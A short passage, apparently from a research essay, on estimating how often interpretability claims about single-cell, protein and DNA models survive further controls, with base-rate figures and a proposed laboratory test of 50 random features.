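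By Kendiukhov's count, at most about half of the hypotheses that beat their main control also beat all the others. This suggests that a similar claim about a single-cell model, tested against only one control, has roughly even odds of surviving the rest. The count also gives a rough starting figure for the base-rate calculation. If 10% of candidates are true instead of 5%, the share of positive results that are true after one test rises from 46% to 64%.

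No comparable count seems to exist for features of protein and DNA models. Researchers could get one by choosing 50 unlabelled features at random, writing down what each predicts and testing all 50 in a laboratory. Even if every prediction failed, they would learn that the success rate for such features is probably below 6%.
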